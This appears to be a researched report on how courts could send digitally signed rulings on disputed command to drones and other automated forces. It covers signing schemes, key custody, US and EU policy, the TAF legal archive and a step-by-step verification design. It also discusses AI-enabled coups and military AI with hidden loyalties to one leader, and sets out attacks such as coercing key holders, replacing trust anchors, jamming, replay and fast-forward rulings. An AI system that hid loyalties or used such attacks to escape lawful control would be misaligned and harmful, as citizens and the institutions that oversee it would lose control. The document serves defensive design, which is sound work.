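# Key custody, signing ceremonies and duress codes for institutions whose rulings automated forces must obey

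## What would it take for automated forces to accept a signed ruling?

A signed ruling is a court's or legislature's decision in digital form, with signatures that a machine can check. It would matter most in a country whose armed forces consist largely of drones, robots and AI systems that carry out orders with few or no humans in between. If two people both claimed command and a court decided between them, the machines would have to receive the decision in a form they could recognise and the loser could not forge.

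The problem of telling a rightful order from one that merely arrives through the right channel predates automated forces. In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to launch nuclear missiles. After class, according to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?*, he asked his teacher how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". He assumed that some check existed. The Air Force pulled him out of the course. Hering told a board of inquiry that his oath bound him to carry out only lawful orders, so he needed some way to recognise one. The Air Force held that this was beyond his "need to know", according to Slate's *An unsung hero of the nuclear age* (2011). He appealed for two years but had to leave the service.

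Missile crews had authentication codes, which showed that an order came from the office entitled to send it but gave no information about the person in that office. James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's defence secretary, reportedly addressed this gap by orally instructing subordinates to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the president. Courts and Congress had no role in the procedure, and decades later Dick Cheney, then vice-president, still said that the president "doesn't have to check with the courts" before a launch.

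In *Authenticating the Authenticators*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2011) drew a general lesson from the case: "Any chain of authentication ultimately rests on trust." Neither better codes nor a signed ruling would remove the need for trust, but a signed ruling would move some of it from the person at the top of the chain of command to a second institution. A nuclear launch decision takes minutes, which leaves no time to involve a second institution, but a dispute over who commands the army can last days or weeks, long enough for judges to hear it.

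### Two claimants, one army

Suppose that after a disputed election Adams and Baker both claim to be commander-in-chief, and both send orders to the same drone squadrons. Baker's people hold the defence ministry and its communications equipment, so Baker's orders carry every mark of a genuine order. The supreme court then rules for Adams.

Human officers would learn of the ruling by watching a judge read it on television, calling a colleague at another base, asking a military lawyer, or waiting to see what everyone else did. A drone has only what comes over its data link and what its builders put into its software. If the court can send it a file headed "Judgment", Baker can send one too.

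The machine therefore needs a way to tell the court's text from a forgery. It also needs a rule, set before the dispute began, that the court's ruling on command outranks an order from whoever controls the ministry. Cryptography can detect forgeries, but it can't make anyone adopt the rule, which is a decision about how to build an army.

### A signature in small numbers

Suppose the whole ruling is "Obey Adams". The court first reduces the text to a short number, called the hash. In this toy version, it adds up the letters' positions in the alphabet, divides the total by 33 and keeps the remainder. The letters of "Obey Adams" add up to 85, so the hash is 19.

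The court's signing key is a secret number, in this example 7. The court raises 19 to the seventh power, which gives 893,871,739, then divides by 33 and again keeps the remainder. The result, 13, is the signature, which the court sends out with the text.

Every drone holds the court's public key, the pair of numbers 3 and 33, which the court can safely publish. When a drone receives the ruling, it computes the hash of the text itself and gets 19. It then raises the signature, 13, to the third power, which gives 2,197, and divides by 33. The remainder is also 19, so the drone accepts the signature.

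Now Baker's staff intercept the message and change one word to make it read "Obey Baker". The letters add up to 84 and the hash becomes 18, but the old signature still gives 19, so the drone rejects the message. The signature that would fit the new text is 6, but it is computed using the secret 7.

Numbers this small make the scheme insecure, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and use simple arithmetic to recover the signing key. The toy hash is just as weak, because rearranging a text's letters doesn't change its hash. The scheme is called RSA, after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. Working versions use numbers hundreds of digits long, and hash functions chosen so that finding two texts with the same hash should be impractical. Their security depends on these calculations being hard, and lasts only as long as nobody finds a much faster method.

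Somebody also has to put the court's public key into the drone. A public key that a machine accepts without further proof and uses to check all other keys is called a trust anchor. The anchor need not belong to the judge who signs. Its owner can issue a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular office or person, so a drone with a single anchor can accept a newly appointed judge's key. The signing key normally sits in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs on request and does not release the key. The module keeps a thief from copying the key, but an authorised user can still be forced to sign.

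Control of the anchor is a large part of the political problem. If Baker's engineers can load a new one into the drones, they can change which court's rulings the drones obey. Deciding who may replace an anchor during a dispute is among the hardest problems any design would face.

### What a recipient would want to know

A recipient of the ruling for Adams might want to know that nobody has altered the text, that the right institution issued it, that the institution acted freely, and that the ruling is lawful. A valid signature alone shows only that nobody has altered the text.

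A valid signature shows that someone used the court's signing key. This amounts to proof that the court issued the ruling only if nobody else can use that key. If a clerk has copied the key, or if Baker's soldiers have seized the building and know how to work the signing device, the signature will still be valid. Automated forces can therefore rely on a signature to identify the issuer only as far as guards, procedures and loyal staff keep the key under the court's control.

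Coercion leaves even less of a trace. A judge whose family Baker is holding hostage will produce the same signature, 13, as a judge who signs freely. The toy scheme leaves no room for a hidden warning, because the text and the key completely determine the signature. Some common schemes mix a fresh random number into each signature, which lets a signer hide a mark that only a chosen recipient can read. The ordinary signature check will not reveal that mark.

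Lawfulness is the most awkward requirement because software can check only part of it. Software can count how many judges signed and confirm that each held a valid certificate on the day. It cannot determine from the text and signatures whether the court had jurisdiction, or whether a claimant packed the bench the month before. In most legal systems, the court itself has the final say on these questions. A designer could treat a ruling as lawful if the court with final authority issued it, but lawfulness would then depend on the same evidence as origin, which again depends on key custody.

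Hering's codes covered origin and alteration from this list, but his question was about lawfulness and the state of mind of the person giving the order. A signed ruling would have given him an independent institution's answer on who held command, which he lacked, but it would have left most of his question unanswered. If the court rules for Adams, and Adams then orders an atrocity, the ruling confirms only that the order came from the rightful commander.

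### Proposals for military machines that obey the law

The case for building such a check into automated forces rests on what human soldiers do now. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators need other people to fight and administer for them, which spreads power around. Machines that fully replace soldiers could remove that need. The paper warns of military systems loyal to a single person, and argues that a head of state could push for systems that put the leader's commands first "despite nominal legal constraints". The leader would not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

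Their remedies mostly aim to spread control. Governments should buy military AI from several providers, and no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. Developers should train systems to follow the law, audit them for hidden loyalties, and secure them even against the developers' own senior executives. The authors concede that a powerful leader might remove many of these measures while seizing power. The recommendations in their summary include rules for the machines and oversight of the people who run them, but no way for a court to address the machines directly.

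O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in government should be loyal to their superiors only within the bounds of the law, and that designers should build them to refuse illegal orders. They think a government staffed by agents without that limit, which they call "AI henchmen", would be far more prone to tyranny. They also argue that current systems can already read statutes and cases in ordinary language, with some reliability, whereas older scholarship assumed that programmers would have to translate each legal rule into code. A court might therefore be able to sign its judgment as written and leave the machine to interpret it.

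The core tasks listed for such an agent are finding the applicable law, reasoning about it, tracking changes and consulting lawyers in hard cases. The list omits checking that a legal text is genuine, which is the task that matters in the case of Adams and Baker. If a law-following squadron receives two contradictory judgments, one of them forged, it cannot choose between them by legal reasoning, because the forgery may be better drafted. A signature would show which judgment is genuine, but it would not make a squadron built to be loyal to Baker obey it, so both signed rulings and law-following design are needed.

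Law always has gaps, and in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) expects clever AI systems to be good at finding them. He proposes forbidding AI by default in the most easily abused functions of the US executive, possibly including military deployments at home, until Congress passes a law approving a specific system. The president would have to submit a technical description, test results and planned safeguards, and Congress could add conditions. O'Keefe doesn't propose signed rulings or any other use of cryptography, but such a law would be a natural place to require that a system carry a court's public key, and it would let Congress impose the requirement before any dispute began. The plan's obvious weakness, which he admits, is that it depends on a Congress "hobbled by gridlock".

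### The commander's view, and American policy in 2026

Armed forces have reasons to want machines that obey only their commanders. An enemy who stole a court's signing key could stop any weapon built to obey the court's rulings. Civilian control of the military has also always run through the chain of command, so an officer may see a court's direct authority over a machine as a way around civilian control. The Pentagon has publicly expressed a similar view, with an official telling Bloomberg News that its AI "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision".

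The Pentagon has acted on the same view in its contracts. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the department took coercive measures against the company.

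On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump made the chain of command the central idea of US policy on military AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which it defines as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". This definition works well enough in ordinary times, but in a contest between Adams and Baker, the two sides would dispute who is properly designated and whose objective is lawful. The memorandum does not mention signed rulings, and it gives neither courts nor Congress a part in settling those questions.

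One of its clauses would still affect any design. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A court is neither a company nor an adversary, so the clause does not obviously prevent a court from holding a key. It does seem to rule out the easiest way to protect that key from the executive, which is to leave the manufacturer in control of the trust anchor. The government would then hold the anchor, and in a dispute over command, "the government" may mean Baker.

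The memorandum also gave the Pentagon until 3 September, 90 days, to update Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy in weapons. According to 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Washington Post, the government had published no new version by late September. No report of a release had surfaced by 5 December. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. This assumes a human who can ask Hering's question, and the directive does not specify what the machine should do when two such humans disagree.

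Congress has been working on rules for autonomous weapons, though not on this point. The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would require human supervision of these weapons, ways to intervene or shut them down, and records of how they select targets. According to Liang, the power to intervene would go to the operators, who are within the chain of command. The House version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon. The fate of both was uncertain when Liang wrote.

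The forces are still some way from full automation, but the plans are concrete. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that revised targeting doctrine, approved in April without public notice, foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and accepts that future wars may require completely autonomous ones. The Pentagon says its current AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Planners also aim to start initial operations on 1 October 2027 at a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. They intend to confer with Congress about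 its powers by the end of December 2026. If Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary can delegate existing authorities instead, according to the planners' memo, as reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

As far as the public record shows, no armed force has machines that check a court's or legislature's signature before obeying a commander, and nobody has published a full design for such a system. Secrecy makes this finding somewhat less certain, since armies do not publicize how their weapons authenticate orders and the June memorandum provides for a classified annex. But keeping such a check wholly secret would be odd, because the court would have to know that it held a key, and the check could not deter a claimant who had never heard of it.

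## Which courts and legislatures already sign their acts digitally?

Phone companies and search engines have a milder version of the drone's problem. They have to decide whether orders from courts they have no other dealings with are genuine. In the United States, they have often had little evidence except a copy of a judge's handwritten signature, which is easy to fake.

According to CyberScoop's *Wyden bill would require digital signatures for sensitive court orders*, a county prosecutor in New York forged court orders to tap the phones of a police detective she was attracted to and a female colleague. She cut copies of judges' signatures out of real documents, taped them onto orders she had written and sent the orders to mobile phone companies. A court convicted her in 2018. In 2019, CBS News examined thousands of requests for Google to remove material from the web and found 60 documents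 with forged judges' signatures. Some came from restaurants trying to remove bad reviews, and two came from a child sex offender trying to hide information about the crimes.

### A bill to make American courts sign

In July 2021, U.S. Senators Ron Wyden, Thom Tillis and Sheldon Whitehouse introduced a remedy, the *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021* (S. 2547). It would have required federal, state and tribal courts to digitally sign certain orders addressed to anyone who was not a party to the case. It covered search warrants and orders for wiretaps, foreign-intelligence surveillance, the removal of web content and the seizure of domain names. It also covered orders under the All Writs Act, which courts use to make outsiders help carry out their decisions. A court that had ruled for Adams and wanted a drone manufacturer's help might well use the All Writs Act.

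The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes the US government's standard for digital signatures, would have had two years to propose open technical standards for the courts. The standards would have had to support audits that showed a court whether someone had lost, stolen or misused its keys. The courts' Administrative Office would then have certified the standards, and NIST would have revised them every five years. At least one trial court in each federal circuit would have had to start signing within two years of certification, and all federal courts within four. After six years, or eight if the judges' governing body chose to delay, no federal court could have issued a covered order without a digital signature. The whole change would have taken eight to ten years.

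The bill's most useful idea for automated forces is the consequence it attached to a missing signature. Once the rules took full effect, a company could ignore an unsigned order without risking punishment for contempt of court, and anyone who sued to enforce such an order would lose and pay costs. A drone would need a similar rule in its software. On a smaller scale, Congress already requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, an executive body, to sign its subpoenas digitally, and recipients must treat an unsigned one as invalid.

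In *Wyden, Tillis and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Combat Counterfeit Court Orders* (2021), published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, Wyden said that tech policy has many hard problems but "this isn't one of them". That is fair for the mathematics, but key custody is harder, and the bill relied on the executive branch for it. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the federal government's property and purchasing, would have offered courts a free signing service "without the court having to hold and secure the long-term cryptographic keys". If a court's signing system broke down, the Attorney General could have vouched for an order and had it delivered by hand with a certificate.

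This is convenient for a wiretap order, though a little worrying, since the New York forger was herself a prosecutor. It would be disastrous in the dispute between Adams and Baker, because if Baker controlled the executive branch, he would control both the agency that held the court's keys and the official who could certify an order without them.

The bill gave the judiciary one emergency power, which let the Chief Justice waive the signature requirement for 30 days at a time if the signing systems of five or more courts failed at once. The waiver would keep the courts working during an outage, but it would also give a forger a reason to cause one.

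The bill lapsed without becoming law when the 117th Congress ended in January 2023. The Senate had referred it to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and ProPublica's tracking page, *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021*, lists no later action.

Wyden returned to court technology in June 2026, this time with Senator John Kennedy. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Open Courts Act of 2026*, would replace the federal courts' ageing electronic filing and records systems with a single system that the public could use for free. The bill does not revive the signature requirement. The new system would give every order a machine-readable citation and let outside software retrieve documents automatically, so software could find a ruling easily but would have to rely on the source website for assurance that the ruling was genuine. The bill also leaves out the Supreme Court,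 the court most likely to choose between Adams and Baker.

The new bill is the better model in one respect, because it would not oblige the courts to give the executive privileged access to any of their systems and would let them waive an executive-branch security rule if it exposed confidential judicial information. Fix the Court's *Group letter on the Open Courts Act* (2026) shows that in mid-June the bill's supporters were still asking the Judiciary Committee's chairman to schedule a session to amend and vote on it.

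### Signed orders in the European Union

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation took effect on 18 August 2026. It lets judicial authorities in one member state order an online service provider in another to hand over data, usually without involving the authorities of the provider's own country, according to Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence day one is approaching*. The provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours in urgent cases, as Baker McKenzie's *European criminal law enforcement is stepping up* (2026) explains. A provider ordered to preserve data must do so immediately.

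The orders travel through a network that connects the member states' systems. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1550* (2025) sets the network's technical rules, which call for certificates from trusted authorities and proof of where each message came from. Electronic signatures can supply that proof, as can electronic seals, which are signatures made in an organisation's name. A seal suits a court because the recipient needs to know that the court issued the order, regardless of which clerk sent it.

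The rules also call for proof of receipt, so that a provider can't deny having received an order. A court would want the same from an army. If each squadron's machines returned a signed receipt, the judges would know which units had the ruling, though not whether those units would obey it. A missing receipt would mean that a unit had lost contact or that someone was blocking its messages.

Providers can use the network through a web page or connect their own software to it. Connected software can receive a court's order and check its origin before any employee opens it. This is probably the closest existing equivalent to sending a signed ruling to a machine. But the technical rules deal with delivering messages, and even the eight-hour deadline leaves time for a lawyer to read the order and object to it. As in the American bill, the system is weakest during an outage, when the authorities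 may use other channels if they log details such as the case number, time, sender and recipient.

The network is also new. According to a European Commission timeline, the duty to use it starts one year after its technical rules are adopted, and the Commission adopted them on 28 July 2025. On the day the regulation took effect, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other member states. The EU still plans to use the approach more widely. In January, the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/101* (2026) set out specifications for a similar network for other cross-border court procedures.

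### Signatures on bills and statutes

The US Congress has published digitally signed texts for years. The Government Publishing Office, part of the legislative branch, signs every bill posted on congress.gov. But the signature authenticates only the text. A machine that treated any signed text from Congress as law would obey S. 2547, which is posted there but never reached a vote.

More than 20 state legislatures have enacted the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act, a template for signed law. It requires official electronic legal texts to be as trustworthy as their paper counterparts and to remain accessible and verifiable over time.

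The most developed system for meeting these requirements is The Archive Framework (TAF). Vaderna, Nikolić and colleagues presented it at a security conference in February 2026, in *Enhancing Legal Document Security and Accessibility with TAF*. TAF grew out of work that began in Washington, D.C., in 2017. The city later adopted the uniform act, which created a formal need for law that people could still verify after many years, and the developers started TAF in 2019.

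TAF combines two existing tools, Git and The Update Framework. Git, which programmers use to track changes to software, stores every version of a set of files, but on its own it lets whoever controls the server rewrite that history. The Update Framework protects software updates with signatures from several keys. It accepts only the newest version and treats an older one as a possible attack, which makes sense for software but doesn't work for a judge who needs the law as it stood in 2020.

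Suppose a city publishes its laws in January and amends them in March and June. Git identifies each version by a hash of its contents and the previous version's identifier, so changing one word of the January text would change all three identifiers. Each time the city publishes a version, its staff also sign a small record containing the identifier. TAF keeps these records in a separate chain.

A library that wants a copy must first confirm it has the right starting point, for instance by contacting the city directly. Its software then goes through the signed records one at a time, checking that each record carries enough valid signatures and that the identifier matches the text. If any check fails, the software stops and keeps the last version that passed.

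The records can also contain legal dates, such as the day a law was enacted and the day it took effect, so a reader can ask what the law was on 1 January 2023 and get a signed answer. There may be more than one answer, because publishers correct mistakes and TAF keeps each version as people understood it at the time. In a dispute over command, a court might have to decide which version of the succession law applied on the day a president died, and an altered date would be as useful to Baker as an altered text.

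TAF can detect a date that someone changed without the signing keys, but it has no trusted clock. The publisher decides which dates to sign, and the computer running the system supplies the current time. If a law is due to take effect on Friday, someone who can change that computer's clock may be able to bring it into force on Tuesday.

### What TAF defends against

Publishers sign with small hardware devices that hold the keys. In most uses of The Update Framework, the most powerful keys stay offline and several people must sign, for example three out of six. The developers of The Archive Framework (TAF) encourage publishers to require several signatures in the same way for changes to the law.

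Vaderna and colleagues designed the system with three kinds of attacker in mind. They consider an outsider who breaks into a hosting service such as GitHub the most likely. An insider, or someone who has taken over an insider's computer, might also get hold of one signing device. The least likely, in their view, is a state that can force internet companies to cooperate and manipulate network traffic on a large scale. They assume that even this state cannot reach the offline keys.

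TAF's software caught five of the seven attacks tested outright, including false texts planted by someone with access to the hosting account, altered dates, and old records that an attacker with some stolen keys tried to pass off as current. The sixth attack deleted recent changes from every online copy. A reader who had already downloaded those changes got an error message, but the shortened history looked valid to a new reader. A factory-new drone, or one with a wiped memory, would be in the new reader's position.

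In the seventh attack, the attacker had enough keys to meet every threshold, and the software accepted the false law without raising an alarm. The developers point out that such an attack requires physical or coercive access to several devices held by different people, which is much more than an attacker needs against an ordinary software update system. That is reasonable protection for a city's building code but not for the law on who commands an army, because Baker could send soldiers to the key holders' homes and coerce them.

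TAF does not secure the publishers' accounts, because its developers reason that a break-in there should do no harm without the keys. It also does not protect against attacks that cut off all network access, or against anyone breaking its main signature methods before 2035. Another weakness comes from Git, which by default still uses an old hash function called SHA-1. Researchers have produced different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Moving to a stronger function would change every identifier in the existing archives, so the developers are waiting for better support from hosting services.

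### Fourteen jurisdictions and a stopwatch

Fourteen American jurisdictions use TAF, including Washington, D.C., the cities of Baltimore and San Mateo, eight tribal governments, and Maryland, where the statewide rollout was still under way when the paper appeared.

The developers timed the software on the archives of five of these publishers, using a fast desktop computer:

| Publisher | Signed steps in the history | Time to check them | Total time, including download |
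|---|---|---|---|
| City of San Mateo | 3,346 | 20.8 seconds | 60.3 seconds |
| Pueblo tribal government (sanipueblo) | 2,336 | 14.8 seconds | 37.4 seconds |
| Mohican tribal government | 643 | 3.9 seconds | 13.6 seconds |
| Washington, D.C. | 582 | 3.6 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Chippewa tribal government (tmchippewa) | 295 | 2.1 seconds | 11.4 seconds |

Downloading took most of the time, especially for Washington's large files. Once a reader has a copy, checking one new change to San Mateo's laws takes less than a third of a second. San Mateo's current laws fill about 600 megabytes, and the software never needed more than 250 megabytes of working memory in the tests. On these figures, storage and computing time don't look like serious obstacles to giving a military machine a verified copy of the law. A small drone has a much weaker processor than the test computer, but it would need only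 a few laws.

There is less evidence on usability. Staff at every publisher received training, and the software prompts them to insert their signing devices and handles the remaining steps. Some were reluctant at first to let others see their archives, because in their old systems anyone who could read a database could usually also change it. They also had to get used to being unable to edit old records unnoticed, since under TAF a correction appears as a new signed version and the mistake stays on record. Several publishers reviewed decades of material before joining and found missing paragraphs and wrong numbering dating back to the 1970s.

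All this comes from the developers' own account of working with their users. A proper study of whether clerks without technical training can replace a key or recover from a deleted history was still in progress. In a crisis, those tasks would matter most, since the usual technician might be unreachable or working for the other side.

### Reading the law and obeying it

A law-following squadron of the kind O'Keefe and his colleagues propose needs a genuine copy of the law to reason from. TAF would suit this part of the job well, because it could supply one with its dates and full history. The squadron could keep that copy on board and check it offline, as visitors are meant to be able to do at the public library kiosks now testing TAF.

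A ruling on command, by contrast, must reach machines quickly, through channels that Baker may control, and the machines must change their behaviour as a result. Under TAF, the reader decides what to do with a verified text, and the signature comes from the office that publishes the law, which may not be the body that made it. A court could hardly use the same arrangement, because its publishing staff would then decide when a judgment takes effect on an army.

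When a check fails, TAF's software keeps the last version that passed. In a library, the worst result is that someone reads an outdated law. But suppose drones used the same rule and Baker, a defeated president, refused to leave office. Their last valid instruction would be to obey him, so he could keep control of them by jamming the court's message, without forging anything or stealing any keys.

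TAF's developers warn that a government could pressure every domestic publisher and host into rewriting the record while a library abroad kept the authentic version. TAF's software could not determine which copy was right, and the developers leave that conflict unsolved. A historian could take several months to compare the copies and weigh the circumstances, but a drone would need to be told in advance which one to accept.

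## How would a ruling be signed and checked, step by step?

Suppose that, in the dispute between Adams and Baker, the supreme court's nine judges decide by five votes to four that Adams holds command. The court needs a message that a drone can check for itself and that Baker, who still controls the defence ministry, can't usefully alter, reuse or delay.

Most of the parts already exist in software update systems, which also have to distinguish a current, genuine instruction from an old or false one. *RFC 9124* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz) lists the information that an update notice for small internet-connected devices should carry. The specification of The Update Framework, one of the two tools behind TAF, describes the attacks such a notice has to withstand.

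### From an opinion to an order

Judges write for lawyers, who fill in much that the text leaves out. In Bush v. Gore, which in effect settled the US presidential election of 2000, the Supreme Court reversed a Florida court's decision and sent the case back for "further proceedings not inconsistent with this opinion". The judgment did not declare anyone president, but readers knew the electoral calendar and the state of the count, so they understood that the recount was over and that George W. Bush had won.

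An opinion also sets out the losing side's arguments and often comes with a dissent that reaches the opposite conclusion. Judges in the majority may agree on the result for different reasons. The result may also depend on an event outside the text, such as the end of a recount.

Signing the whole opinion and letting each machine interpret it would be risky, even if machines rarely made mistakes. If one drone in a thousand misread the opinion, 20 drones in a force of 20,000 would obey the wrong commander. Opinions also quote the parties' filings, so Baker's lawyers could try to plant wording there that misleads a machine.

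The alternative, which update systems use, is to attach a short order written in a fixed vocabulary. Moran and colleagues recommend fixed-size codes for identifying devices because free text is prone to error, and they forbid a device to base any decision on the text meant for humans. But somebody has to translate the opinion into this vocabulary and may get it wrong. The vocabulary will also lack terms for situations nobody foresaw, such as a ruling that Adams commands everything except the units in one province until officials there finish a recount.

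The short order is still safer for a machine to act on, and the court can include the opinion's hash in it so that nobody can attach a different opinion later. An AI model on the drone could read both and raise an alarm if they seemed to conflict. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026), in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, propose a similar one-way rule for payments, under which a warning from a monitoring system can pause a payment but a clean report can't replace missing authorisation. Under that rule, the model could make the drone stop and wait but could never decide whose orders it obeys.

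### The fields of the message

The court numbers all its rulings about command in a single series. Two years earlier, ruling 41 recognised Baker, who had properly won the previous election. The new order is number 42.

| Field | Value in the example | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing body | Supreme Court | A lower court's genuine order passes for the supreme court's |
| Case number | 117 | Somebody reuses an order from a different dispute |
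| Instruction | Code 01 (recognise as commander): Adams | Machines interpret the same sentence differently |
| Forces covered | All automated units | An order meant for one base moves the whole army |
| Start time | 10 January, 18:00 UTC | Units change commanders at different moments |
| Expiry time | 24 January, 18:00 UTC | Somebody delivers the order long after the facts have changed |
| Sequence number | 42 | An old ruling displaces a newer one |
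| Ruling replaced | 41 | A unit misses a ruling without noticing |
| Hash and length of the opinion | A long number; 212,480 bytes | Somebody swaps the opinion, or floods the unit with an endless file |

A drone may accept the order only before the expiry time, but once accepted, the order stays in force until a later one replaces it. Otherwise Baker could win by keeping the judges from meeting until the ruling for Adams expired.

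The clerk prepares the order, and each of the five judges in the majority signs it with a personal key. (The court could instead have one key, split among its members.) The signatures travel alongside the order because a signature cannot be part of the text it covers. The judges' certificates go with them.

The drone must count each key only once, however many times that key has signed the ruling. The Update Framework's specification includes this rule. Without it, Baker could reach the threshold by stealing one judge's key and signing with it five times.

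### What the machine checks

A drone that receives the order works through these steps:

1. Check the length and format. Discard a message that is too long or does not follow the format.
2. Trace each judge's certificate back to the trust anchor and confirm that it belongs to a member of the named court. Ignore any signature that fails.
3. Compute the hash of the order and count the valid signatures from different keys. Discard the order if there are fewer than five.
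4. Compare the sequence number with that of the last accepted ruling. Discard a lower number and ignore an exact duplicate. If the number is the same but the text differs, go on hold.
5. Compare the start and expiry times with the clock. Store an order that has not yet started. Discard one that has expired, and ask for a newer one.
6. Look up the instruction and the forces covered. If the code is unknown, go on hold. If the order concerns only other units, pass it on and change nothing.
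7. Save the number and the instruction in permanent memory, switch to the new commander and send the court a signed receipt.

The drone must check the signature before it records any sequence number. Otherwise, anyone with a radio could send an unsigned "ruling 900" and make the drone treat every real ruling as out of date. The drone saves the number before it switches commanders so that a power cut in between cannot erase it. Syed and colleagues add that restoring an old copy of a system's disk must not bring back its old rules.

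Their protocol also puts a request on hold whenever its effects are unclear or required evidence is missing, and a valid signature is never enough by itself. A hold in a payment system leaves the money where it is, but a drone on hold is still armed and may be in the air, so its designers have to decide what it does during the hold. In this example, it accepts no attack orders from either claimant, but may defend itself and return to base.

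Only a message with enough valid signatures should cause a hold. If an unsigned message could cause one, a foreign enemy could disarm the army with a transmitter. The drone therefore discards forgeries and carries on as before.

Some evidence suggests that software can apply checks like these reliably. A prototype by Syed and colleagues refused all 1,200 bad requests in their tests and accepted 3,000 valid ones. But the requests were synthetic, and malicious ones passed when the researchers deliberately compromised the source of the customers' instructions. Programmers can also implement a sound design incorrectly. According to Cybersecurity Help, one version of The Update Framework's software failed to check properly for old files, so an attacker could make it install outdated programs.

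### Old, late and shortened rulings

Suppose Baker rebroadcasts ruling 41, which names him as commander and carries genuine signatures. A drone that has accepted ruling 42 discards ruling 41 at step 4. A drone that never received ruling 42 is already obeying ruling 41, so the rebroadcast changes nothing, but the drone still does not detect that its ruling is out of date. The Update Framework calls this a freeze attack.

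The framework addresses this with an automated process that regularly signs a dated statement identifying the latest version. A court's server could do this every hour. A drone that received a statement naming ruling 42, but not the ruling itself, would detect that the ruling was missing. The key for these statements has to stay online, where it is easier to steal, but a thief could use it only to hide a new ruling, not to forge one.

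A ruling that arrives late is harder to deal with. Suppose the court finds a mistake on 15 January and issues ruling 43, which puts the speaker of parliament in temporary command. Adams's supporters save a copy of ruling 42 and send it to squadrons that have been out of contact. Any squadron that already has ruling 43 discards the copy because its number is lower, and after 24 January every squadron with a working clock discards it as expired. Until then, a squadron that has missed ruling 43 will accept ruling 42 unless it waits for the court's hourly statement before acting. A shorter expiry period would leave less time for this to happen, but would shut out more units that lost contact for innocent reasons.

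Shortened messages are the easiest to catch. If an order excluded the units guarding nuclear weapons and somebody cut out the exception, the hash would change and all five signatures would fail. Removing one signature would leave only four. If somebody blocked ruling 42 entirely, a drone still on ruling 41 would detect the gap when ruling 43 arrived, because ruling 43 would name 42 as the one it replaced. The court should make every order complete in itself, so that the drone can act on ruling 43 without ruling 42.

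### A unit with no contact and no clock

Moran and colleagues make the sequence number compulsory but the expiry time optional, because a device can enforce an expiry time only if it has a trustworthy clock. A local clock must never run backwards, even after a power cut, and the device must be able to authenticate a remote source of time. A jammed drone may have neither, and an enemy can fake the time signals from navigation satellites.

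The drone still has the last hourly statement it received. The true time can't be earlier than the time in that statement, so the drone can reject any order that had expired by then. It can also count the hours since the statement arrived, as long as its battery lasts.

The drone could then go on hold after a set time without a statement, such as 72 hours. If the limit is short, a foreign enemy could disarm the force by jamming it for a few hours, but if it is long, Baker could jam the court's messages and keep the squadrons' obedience for days or weeks. The Update Framework concedes that an attacker who controls the network can always block updates, and promises only that the software will notice. A legislature could at least set different limits for different machines, perhaps a few hours for strike drones near the capital and several weeks for supply vehicles.

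A drone that has lost all power cannot measure how long it was off, so it should restart on hold. Once it has two-way contact, it should send the court's server a random number, which the server signs together with the number of the latest ruling. A recording of an older reply would contain a different random number, so Baker could not use it.

### When two valid rulings conflict

Suppose the drone receives two versions of ruling 42, one for Adams and one for Baker, each with five valid signatures from the same nine-member court. That makes ten signatures from nine judges, so at least one judge's key signed both. That judge may have changed sides or acted under threat, or somebody may have stolen the key. With a threshold of six, at least three keys would have to sign both versions, and with a threshold of seven, at least five. A higher threshold makes contradictory rulings harder to produce,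 but it has the same effect on legitimate ones. After a five-to-four vote, the court could not certify the result unless dissenting judges also signed.

One rule for conflicts is that the highest court wins. This follows ordinary law and works well if a provincial court contradicts the supreme court. It doesn't resolve the conflict if the supreme court contradicts the legislature, or if Baker appoints nine new judges and calls them the supreme court. Similarly, The Update Framework keeps the keys of separate publishers apart, but the software that uses it has to decide what to do when the publishers disagree.

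Under another rule, drones obey the ruling with the highest sequence number. Anyone who could force five judges to sign once could then have them sign a ruling with the largest number the format allows, which no later ruling could exceed. The framework's term for this is a fast-forward attack. Drones could block it by accepting only the next number in the series, but any unit that had missed a ruling would then reject the later ones, and an attacker who could obtain many signatures would still succeed.

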